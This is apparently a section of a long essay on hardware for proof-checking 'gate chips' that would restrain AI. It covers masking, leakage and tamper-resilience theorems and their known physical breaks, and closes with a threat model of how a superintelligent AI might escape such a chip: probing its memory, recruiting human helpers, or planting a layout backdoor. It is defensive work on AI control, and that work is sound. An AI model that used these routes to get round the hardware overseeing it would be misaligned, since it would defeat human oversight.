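The challenge list at the end of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper includes four problems about hardware:

1. *Bounded errors.* Engineers would calculate how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical model, and turn this into limits on what the device can do.
2. *Tamper detection.* They would prove that the device detects every physically possible attack.
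3. *Design for transparency.* They would lay out chips so that available instruments are certain to find any dangerous change, such as the hidden capacitor in A2.
4. *Robust networks.* They would connect many devices so that the whole resists attacks on some of them.

Omohundro has suggested how the bounded-errors approach might deal with Rowhammer. A formal model of the memory's electromagnetics and materials would identify every dangerous access pattern, and software would then provably translate each program into an equivalent one that avoids those patterns. A very simple theorem of this kind might read:

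> If each access drains at most 1/N of a cell's spare charge, and only drains cells in neighbouring rows, then a program flips no bits as long as it accesses each cell's neighbouring rows fewer than N times between rewrites of that cell.

The proof is one line of arithmetic, but its premises are claims about the weakest cell in every chip, which are hard to establish. In 2014, the weakest cells tested flipped after about 139,000 accesses. By 2020, researchers had found cells that flipped after fewer than 10,000. A generous margin on N would have covered that change, but the model has no term for two effects discovered later: accesses can flip bits two rows away (2021), and holding a row open for longer does much more damage per access (2023).

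Tamper detection is even more ambitious. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the device to survive, because an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They want sensors for temperature, fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and a precise rule for when the device should warn the network or erase its data. They acknowledge that an attacker could disable the device by deliberately triggering the erasure.

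To prove that such a device misses nothing, engineers would need to know the smallest disturbance an intrusion can cause. For ordinary data, physics doesn't set a minimum, because anyone can in principle copy a classical bit without changing it. Measuring an unknown quantum state, however, generally disturbs it. Quantum key distribution uses this effect to let two people agree on a secret key by exchanging photons. Physicists have proved that the two people will detect any eavesdropper who learns a useful amount about the key, whatever technology the eavesdropper has.

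This is probably the closest existing result to the theorem that Tegmark and Omohundro want. In 2010, however, researchers in Norway and Germany showed that bright light could control the photon detectors in two commercial systems, which would have let an eavesdropper copy the whole key undetected. The proof had assumed that the detectors respond to single photons as the theory describes. Two years later, physicists published a protocol whose proof makes no assumption about the detectors but still assumes that the light sources work as described.

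### Circuits that hide their secrets from probes

Shielding and similar defences each deal with a known kind of leak. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner expected attackers to keep finding new kinds, so in *Private Circuits* (2003) they changed the circuit instead of modelling its physics. Their theorem assumes that an attacker can read at most t wires in each clock cycle, and it holds however the information escapes.

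To hide a secret bit x from an attacker with two probes, the circuit stores three bits, called shares. It picks r₁ and r₂ at random and calculates

> r₃ = x ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose x is 1 and the circuit picks r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, so r₃ = 0. An attacker who reads r₁ and r₃ sees two zeros. With r₁ = 0, r₃ is 0 if x = 1 and r₂ = 1, but also if x = 0 and r₂ = 0. Both values of r₂ are equally likely, so the attacker has learned nothing about x. The same holds for any two of the three shares, and in general t + 1 shares hide a bit from t probes.

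The circuit must also calculate with the secret without bringing its shares together. To change x to its opposite, the circuit flips one share. AND is harder. If a and b have two shares each, then

> a AND b = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

A circuit that simply combined the two middle terms would have a wire carrying a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁. This wire always carries 0 if a and b are both 0, and carries 1 half the time otherwise. An attacker who ever reads a 1 there knows that a and b aren't both 0. The safe circuit adds a fresh random bit z first:

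> c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z
>
> c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((z ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁)

The two copies of z cancel in c₁ ⊕ c₂, leaving a AND b, but z hides every intermediate sum from a single probe.

Ishai and colleagues proved that someone who didn't know the secret could use coin tosses to imitate everything the attacker sees, so the attacker's readings contain no information about the secret. The basic proof uses 2t + 1 shares, because a wire carrying a product like a₁b₂ depends on two shares, but a small change to the AND gate reduces this to t + 1. The circuit also re-randomises the shares in its memory every cycle, because otherwise an attacker could read a few at a time until it had them all.

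To protect against ten probes, the basic construction replaces each AND gate with 441 AND gates and 840 XOR (⊕) gates. That would be expensive for a whole processor, but many ciphers need only a few thousand gates.

The theorem needs some limit on the attacker, because no general method can protect circuits from someone who reads every wire. This follows from a 2001 proof that no general method can hide a program's secrets from someone who has its complete code. Ishai and colleagues justified their limit by cost, since a station with five probes is much more expensive than one with a single probe. By 2020 the most advanced station on the market had eight probes. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) read all the registers of a 60-nanometre chip with one laser scan and recovered the key of an AES circuit protected by shares. Doubling the number of shares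 only doubles the work needed for this attack.

The theorem also treats each wire as having one value per clock cycle. In a real chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flicker before it settles. The flicker can depend on shares that the design keeps apart. In 2005 researchers used this effect to extract keys from AES chips protected by shares. Later designs use a model that includes the flicker.

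### Noise instead of a limit on probes

Someone who measures a chip's current gets a blurred view of every wire instead of an exact view of a few. Micali and Reyzin (2003), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, proposed five axioms about all such leakage:

1. Only computation leaks information, so data at rest is safe.
2. The same computation leaks different information on different machines.
3. What leaks depends on the measurement that the attacker chooses.
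4. A component leaks the same information regardless of what runs before or after it.
5. Anything that leaks can be calculated efficiently from the machine's internal state.

Stating axioms is useful because experiments can then refute them. The first axiom is false for real hardware, because attackers can read data from frozen memory chips when nothing is computing with it, and the laser scan reads registers while the clock is stopped. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* replaces this axiom with a limit on how much information leaks. Its encryption and signature schemes stay secure if the attacker learns at most a constant fraction of the secret memory between key updates.

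Some such limit is unavoidable, because no scheme survives the leak of its entire key. *Cryptography with Tamperable and Leaky Memory* (2011) describes schemes that allow any leak shorter than the key, even one 99% as long. But a recording of a chip's current can be millions of times longer than the key, and nobody can easily tell how much of the key it contains. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, note that this kind of limit is hard to verify in practice. They assume instead that the attacker gets a noisy reading of the inputs to every operation, and reduce this case to the theorem about probes:

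1. A sufficiently noisy reading is no more useful than a device that reveals the exact value with a small probability ε and otherwise reveals nothing.
2. If the noise is independent for each operation, the number of values revealed behaves like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. It is very unlikely to be far above its average.
3. As long as that number is at most t, the theorem about t probes applies.

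For example, an AND gate protected against ten probes has about 1,500 wires. If ε is one in a thousand, the attacker learns 1.5 of them on average, and the chance of learning more than ten is less than one in a million. If ε is one in a hundred, the average is 15 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection. Adding shares alone doesn't solve this, because the number of wires grows with the square of the number of shares, so the chip also needs more noise.

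If the premises hold, splitting a bit into random shares makes a power attack much harder. In the earlier example, the bit changed the current by 1 unit amid noise of 100 units, and the attacker could detect it with a million measurements. If the circuit splits the bit into fresh random shares for each run, averaging the readings of each share doesn't reveal the bit. The attacker has to multiply the readings from each run together and average the products across runs, so each added share multiplies the number of measurements needed by about 40,000. With three shares, the attack takes 1.6 × 10^15 measurements, or about 50 years at a million per second.

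Engineers can measure the noise, though only with the instruments they have, and a better sensor would reduce it. Independence is harder to establish because all the shares sit on one piece of silicon and usually draw on one power supply. In 2017 researchers at KU Leuven found that placing the circuits for different shares close together changed how much potentially exploitable information a chip leaked.

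Several of the proofs also had flaws, which Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues reported and either repaired or worked around in *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients* (2024). These included minor errors in the step where Duc and colleagues pass from random to limited probes. A proof checker would have caught such errors, but it couldn't have detected that two shares interact through their wiring.

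### Circuits that erase themselves

Attackers can also change data. In 2004 Rosario Gennaro and four co-authors studied this under the name algorithmic tamper-proof security. They described an attacker who forces one bit of a stored key to 0 and checks whether the device still produces correct signatures. If it does, the bit was already 0. If not, the bit was 1, and the attacker sets it back. Repeating this for each bit recovers a 256-bit key in 256 rounds.

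The remedy was for the manufacturer to sign the memory's contents. The device verifies this signature before using the key and destroys itself if the check fails. The theorem assumes that nobody can tamper with the circuit that does the checking. A gate chip with no secrets consists entirely of parts that anyone may read but nobody may change, so for that chip the theorem assumes exactly what the owners need to establish.

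*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) removes the need for a part that the attacker cannot tamper with. An attacker could force a wire carrying the checker's verdict to read "correct", so the circuit has no single verdict wire. It encodes its data with randomness and redundancy throughout, so that tampering anywhere will probably produce an invalid value, which triggers erasure of the memory. The attacker may set, clear or flip wires anywhere, including in the erasure mechanism, and over time may damage every wire.

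The theorem assumes the attacker can cause at most t such faults in any one area per clock cycle, or any number of faults that can only force wires to 0. It also assumes the attacker can't add wires, since a new wire from the memory to the output would read out the key. Well-equipped attackers can break both limits. A dip in the supply voltage can disturb many parts of a chip at once, and chipmakers use focused ion beams to add connections to prototypes.

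This theorem protects the circuit's secrets but doesn't stop an attacker from forcing its output to "accept". The owners of a gate chip could address this by making permission to run a program depend on a secret. The chip would use the secret to attach an authentication tag to every program that passed the proof check, and a separate processor would run only programs with valid tags. The theorem implies that tampering reveals nothing an attacker couldn't learn from an intact chip, and an intact chip never issues a tag for an unproved program. But an attacker who could tamper with the processor could force the result of its tag check to "accept".

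All these circuits also need random bits that the attacker can't control. *On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography* proves that an attacker who can tamper with each random bit with probability p can break any encryption scheme with probability p. The dopant attack on Intel's design showed that testing a generator's output isn't enough to establish that its bits are outside the attacker's control.

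### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

For their robust networks, Tegmark and Omohundro would start from lectures in which von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as an essential part of how a machine works. One way to reduce errors is to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting component fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

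> ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η = 5% and ε = 1%, this is 1.7%. More rounds of voting can't bring it below 1%, because the last voter may fail.

Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires throughout the machine, without ever returning to a single wire. The signal counts as 1 if nearly all the wires carry 1, and extra components at each stage correct the few that disagree. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) explains that with enough redundancy, the probability of error falls towards zero. Gács (1986) adds that a machine built from unreliable parts must keep renewing the information it stores, because that information is always decaying.

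The parts must already fail rarely. Warren McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it needed better neurons than he could expect real brains to have. Transistors meet this requirement by a wide margin, and even the typical defective chip in Google's tests went weeks between wrong outputs.

The parts must also fail independently, and real hardware falls short of this. Suppose three chips each give a wrong answer one time in a thousand. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a million. If just 1% of each chip's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a design error, the vote fails about 13 times in a million, mostly because of the shared cause. Using different designs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson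 ran 27 independently written programs for the same task on a million inputs, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved, without assuming independence, that a network of at least 3f + 1 devices can reach agreement even if an attacker fully controls f of them. Four devices can tolerate one compromised device, and 3,001 can tolerate a thousand. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want from a network, but the theorem assumes a limit on how many devices the attacker controls. If all 3,001 are identical, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

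### Whether each replacement is an improvement

Omohundro accepts that some physical premises will remain unproved. His example is molecular chaos, the assumption that gas molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities, which physicists use to derive the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules. He would add such assumptions to the formal model as axioms. He says this is risky because a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to violate them. He thinks this unlikely but wants people to watch for it.

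Physicists have already violated a similar assumption on a small scale. In 1950 Erwin Hahn used a radio pulse to realign atomic nuclei whose magnetic directions had spread out and appeared random, which showed that they had kept a hidden order. Nothing like this has broken a chip, but Hahn's result supports Omohundro's warning that an assumption true of undisturbed matter may fail when someone deliberately manipulates the matter.

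A theorem can derive a claim about a device only from other claims about the physical world, so each of these proofs replaces one physical assumption with another. The replacement is worthwhile if the new assumption is weaker, easier to test or harder for an attacker to violate.

| Original assumption | Premise that remains | Can engineers test it? | How an attacker could violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
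| No wire leaks | At most t wires leak per cycle | Only against known instruments | Read all the registers with a laser |
| No wire leaks | Every leak is noisy, with independent noise | The noise, yes; independence, only partly | Use a better sensor, or exploit wiring that links the shares |
| Nobody alters the circuit | Few faults at once in any area, and no new wires | Only against known tools | Disturb the whole chip, or add a wire with an ion beam |
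| No part fails | Parts fail rarely and independently | The rate, yes; independence, only partly | Trigger a fault that all the copies share |
| Photon sources and detectors work as described | The sources work as described | Yes, while the users control them | Tamper with a source |

Every premise in the table is weaker than the assumption it replaces, because the original assumption implies it. This is progress, since a chip that tolerates ten leaking wires is safer than one that tolerates none. The results for testing and attack are less good. A limit on probes describes the attacker's equipment rather than the chip, so it can become false even if the chip doesn't change. This happened when researchers turned a laser technique for diagnosing faulty chips into an attack.

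Omohundro recommends following cryptographers, who base many schemes on a few standard assumptions that people can test in many settings. This works well for SHA-256, because it is the same function everywhere and a failed attack is evidence of its security for everyone who uses it. Chips differ between factories and designs, so measurements of noise or interference on one chip are weaker evidence about another. Omohundro would also like a calculated probability that each physical premise is true, but doesn't think the philosophical foundations for calculating one exist yet.

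A gate chip that holds a signing key should still split the key into shares. The extra circuitry is practical on a small chip, and if an attacker can only measure the chip's current, using three shares could increase the time needed for an attack from a second to decades. The theorems may not apply if the chip is in the hands of a government with a laser microscope and an ion beam, because their premises may no longer be true.

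## How much intelligence helps against physical assumptions

People have already broken many of the physical assumptions behind secure chips, in one case with $159 of parts. The critics' strong claim implies that a more intelligent attacker would also break assumptions that people have tried and failed to break. Some of the best evidence on both sides comes from circuits that no person designed.

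### Circuits designed by trial and error

In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm at the University of Sussex to design a working circuit on a real chip. He describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The algorithm had no built-in knowledge of electronics. It started with random designs, tested them, and made each new generation by combining and randomly changing the better ones. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

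The algorithm could configure 100 cells of an FPGA, but the circuit had no clock and no outside parts. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task impossible.

None of the first 50 designs could do it at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it without visible errors. Thompson then locked cells at constant values to find which ones the circuit needed, and it needed only 32. Some of those had no wired path to the output, so in a digital model of the chip they could not have affected it. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

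Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, running at 25,000 cycles per second and built from ten transistors without capacitors. Ten of his 20 runs produced one. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they had become radios, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The test lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

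Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. Their experiment illustrates Smith's argument about models: the successful oscillators failed to oscillate in simulation, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find.

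So the critics are right that a search can find physical effects that designers left out of their models. But these searches worked by testing candidates on real hardware, and they involved no intelligence. Thompson's search needed 250,000 tests of five seconds each, which took about two weeks. He also gave the algorithm much more freedom than a gate chip gives an attacker. The algorithm could connect cells in ways that designers avoid because digital logic might then no longer be a valid description of the chip. A program submitted to a gate chip can choose instructions and data, but it can't rewire the processor.

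The algorithm also received a finely graded score. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they only recorded whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements went unrewarded. Someone who submits proofs to a gate chip gets similarly coarse feedback, either "accept" or "reject".

The results also depended on the particular hardware. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the algorithm needed up to 100 more generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit made mistakes when a lamp warmed the chip to 43°C or the evening air cooled it to 23.5°C. Replacing the transistors in Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. An attacker who relied on effects this delicate couldn't simply develop an attack on one chip and use it on another. Rowhammer is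 more dangerous because it works on whole product lines.

### Options that nobody can list

A superintelligence could deliberately look for the kind of surprises that a genetic algorithm finds by accident. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A chess novice is in this position against a strong chess program, because a novice who could predict its every move could play just as well.

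An agent may also know facts that its opponents don't. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the 11th century a drawing of an air conditioner. That person might think of cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognise the drawing as a solution without knowing the physics behind it. Defenders can't protect themselves by checking such an agent's options one by one, because they wouldn't recognise the winning one.

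The argument fails for a small enough formal game. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can force a draw against a perfect player, since people can work through every possibility. Proof checking has too many possible moves for that, and nobody can predict which proofs a superintelligence will submit. But people can rule out an outcome without listing an opponent's moves. In chess, a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every legal bishop move stays on the same colour. Soundness limits a proof checker's opponents in the same way. If the axioms are true and every rule leads only from true statements to true statements, no sequence of steps reaches a falsehood.

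Yudkowsky answers that every game and every computer sits inside the real world. A program playing tic-tac-toe might make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet, and pay a bystander to attack its opponent. Layzell's circuits only received radio signals, and they ran on an unusual board, but they show that the first step has some basis in fact.

This is a good reason not to trust a list of known attacks. But it doesn't show that another attack exists, because an unpredictable agent may still have no winning move. Physics also has rules like the bishop's. No chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. The air conditioner is a less worrying precedent than it looks because, as Omohundro argued, people now know the laws that govern ordinary matter. But an attacker could find an unexpected consequence of those laws, as happened with Rowhammer. Defenders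 therefore need limits that cover unknown methods as well as known ones, and some of these limits come from measurement.

### Measurements and noise

In the earlier example of a power attack, a million measurements of a chip's current were enough to pick out a signal of 1 unit amid noise of 100 units. For other values, the number of measurements needed for the same confidence is

> n = (10 × noise / signal)²

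If a designer makes the signal ten times weaker, the attacker needs a hundred times as many measurements. How long it takes to collect them depends on how often the chip performs the operation. A fast server might perform it a million times a second, but the gate chip in the earlier example checks only a million proofs a year.

| Signal, with noise of 100 | Measurements needed | Time at a million per second | Time at a million per year |
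|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 1 second | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 10^8 | 100 seconds | 100 years |
| 0.01 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours | 10,000 years |
| 0.001 | 10^12 | 12 days | 1 million years |

A cleverer attacker could use better statistics than plain averaging, but only up to a point. Claude Shannon's theory of communication limits how much information any observer can get from a noisy reading. If the noise is random and follows a bell curve, the limit is

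> ½ × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits per reading

In the first row of the table, the signal swings half a unit either way from its average, so the ratio of signal power to noise power is 0.5² / 100², or 2.5 × 10^-5. Each reading then yields at most 1.8 × 10^-5 bits, so even a perfect reasoner needs at least 440,000 readings to be sure of one eight-bit byte of an AES key. Averaging needs a million. If the noise is truly random, unlimited intelligence would therefore cut the number of readings by little more than half.

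Intelligence helps more when the noise isn't random. Much of the variation in a chip's current comes from other calculations, and an attacker who could predict those calculations could subtract their effect. Reducing the noise from 100 units to 10 would make the attack a hundred times faster. Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) study circuits that carry out many steps of a cipher at once. The extra activity often defeats ordinary side-channel analysis, but they warn that few people have tested this protection against an adaptive AI. They built a system in which a language model runs the analysis. A designer should count on thermal noise, which nobody can predict, and treat the rest as a temporary obstacle. A cleverer attacker could also find a place to measure where the signal is stronger, which would move the attack up the table.

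An attacker can't obtain measurements, or the instrument that takes them, by reasoning alone. Reasoning also can't give a program more energy than the chip's power supply delivers. It can make the equipment far cheaper, as it did in the TEE.fail attack, but someone still had to solder the device used in that attack and plug it in.

### What AI has found so far

AI systems have found large numbers of security bugs in software. A ProPublica story, republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026. A manager told Microsoft's engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them. An OpenAI model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched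 nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

One recently discovered flaw is in software, although it sounds like a hardware flaw. It is a mistake in EDK II, the open-source code behind most servers' firmware (the software that starts a machine). ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's AI system flagged the mistake in May, and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it in September from the source code alone. The mistake dates from April 2008 and can let an attacker get around Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a machine from starting unapproved software. A gate chip's start-up code could have a similar flaw, but proofs can cover that code.

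There is much less public evidence about silicon. *μRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, which tried instruction sequences on two Intel processor designs, Skylake-X and Raptor Lake. It found sequences that leaked data through instructions the processor starts and then discards, as in a Spectre attack. Like Thompson's algorithm, the agent ran candidates on hardware and looked for faint physical signs, in this case odd timing and cache behaviour.

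Language models have done less well when they had to work from general knowledge. *UGen* tested models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen3 families on writing the code that testers use to check defences against known types of processor attack. The models often got essential parts wrong or put them in the wrong place, and the researchers had to supply the missing expert knowledge. Reproducing a known attack should be easier than discovering a new one. But models have improved quickly, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

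Part of the gap between software and hardware comes from how much access a model has to the design. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools would notice, and the simplest worked best. Processor leaks also rarely cause such failures, but a model looking for a software bug usually has the source code and can run any number of copies of the program. Commercial processor designs are mostly secret, and *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by the chip technology vendor Arteris, notes that models have only a small number of open hardware designs to learn from. Far fewer people are also able to run such searches on hardware. The short list of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

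### Defenders have the first move

The shortage of hardware designs affects outsiders. A chip's designers have all the files, can watch every signal in simulation, and can correct mistakes cheaply until the factory makes the chip. According to MIT lecture slides, Intel's engineers introduced about 8,000 bugs while designing the Pentium 4. A gate chip would be much simpler, but its designers would still benefit from an AI that searched for mistakes before manufacture.

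AI can also reduce the work of proving things enough for proofs to be used widely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The same approach could extend the proofs about a processor, although each proof would still cover only a model of the physical chip.

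AI systems have also started to design processors. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes one called Frostbite, which delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. A gate chip's owners should be careful with such help. If the chip must restrain the same AI that designs it, the owners can check the AI's proofs without trusting it, but a harmful physical effect in the layout might not appear in any proof. People, or a less capable system that they have good reason to trust, should choose the layout rules.

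The designers' advantage ends once the chip is manufactured. Intel introduced an improved defence against Spectre in late 2018. heise's *Black Hat* reports that researchers found a timing flaw, present from the start, that lets an attacker remove this protection. Manufacturers can sometimes work around such problems by updating the processor's internal code, but Dan Luu's *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* points out that many devices never receive updates, so they remain vulnerable as long as they are in use. Even for the EDK II flaw, where corrected code exists, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach the machines.

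The attacker therefore gains an advantage over time. Only the AI systems of 2026 can check the design of a gate chip made that year, but if the chip stays in use until 2036, it has to withstand the systems of 2036. The owners could replace the chip every year or two, which is affordable for a small device that guards a large data centre. Or they could use an FPGA and repair the circuit with a signed update. An update could fix mistakes in the digital design, but not a weakness in the FPGA's own silicon. Using an FPGA would also give an attacker new settings to corrupt, and Thompson's experiment shows how strangely an FPGA can behave when its settings break the usual design rules.

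### Intelligence at each access level

An attacker that can only submit proofs gains the least from physical ingenuity. It might look for a data pattern that disturbs the memory, as in the earlier example, but an AI on a server has no copy of the chip to experiment on. It could simulate the chip if it had the layout, though Layzell's simulated oscillators show that simulations can miss effects their makers didn't expect. A superintelligence might write a much better simulation, and nobody knows how much better, so the owners should withhold the detailed layout and spare chips from the AI and limit how many rejected proofs it can submit.

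Intelligence is far more useful to an attacker that can run accepted programs, because a program can perform millions of experiments on the chip and observe the results from inside. Rowhammer and Spectre both began as attacks of this sort, and the agent in *μRL* worked the same way. The owners can remove much of the feedback by running each program alone, with no clock or outside input, so that it has nothing to time itself against. The program could still disturb memory and read back the result, so the chip also needs memory that resists disturbance and a limit on how long each program runs. Among attackers without human helpers, the critics' argument is most convincing for those that can run accepted programs.

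An attacker standing beside the device benefits more from that access than from intelligence. Human researchers have already defeated commercial server chips with cheap interposers, so those attacks don't require superintelligence. Superintelligence might help against a device like the IBM 4758, whose enclosure nobody seems to have defeated, but no experiment shows how much. An AI without a body also has to recruit someone to do the physical work, so its skill at persuasion may matter more than its knowledge of physics. The owners can protect themselves against this by never leaving one person alone with the device.

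An attacker who can influence manufacture benefits from intelligence again, because most of the work is done on computer files. An AI could study a layout with a million cells, predict how charge would build up in one corner, and hide a change among the other cells. It would have to get the change right with little practice, because a chip takes months to make and neither the attacker nor the owners can patch the finished silicon. That may not be much of an obstacle, since the A2 backdoor worked in every chip its makers tested.
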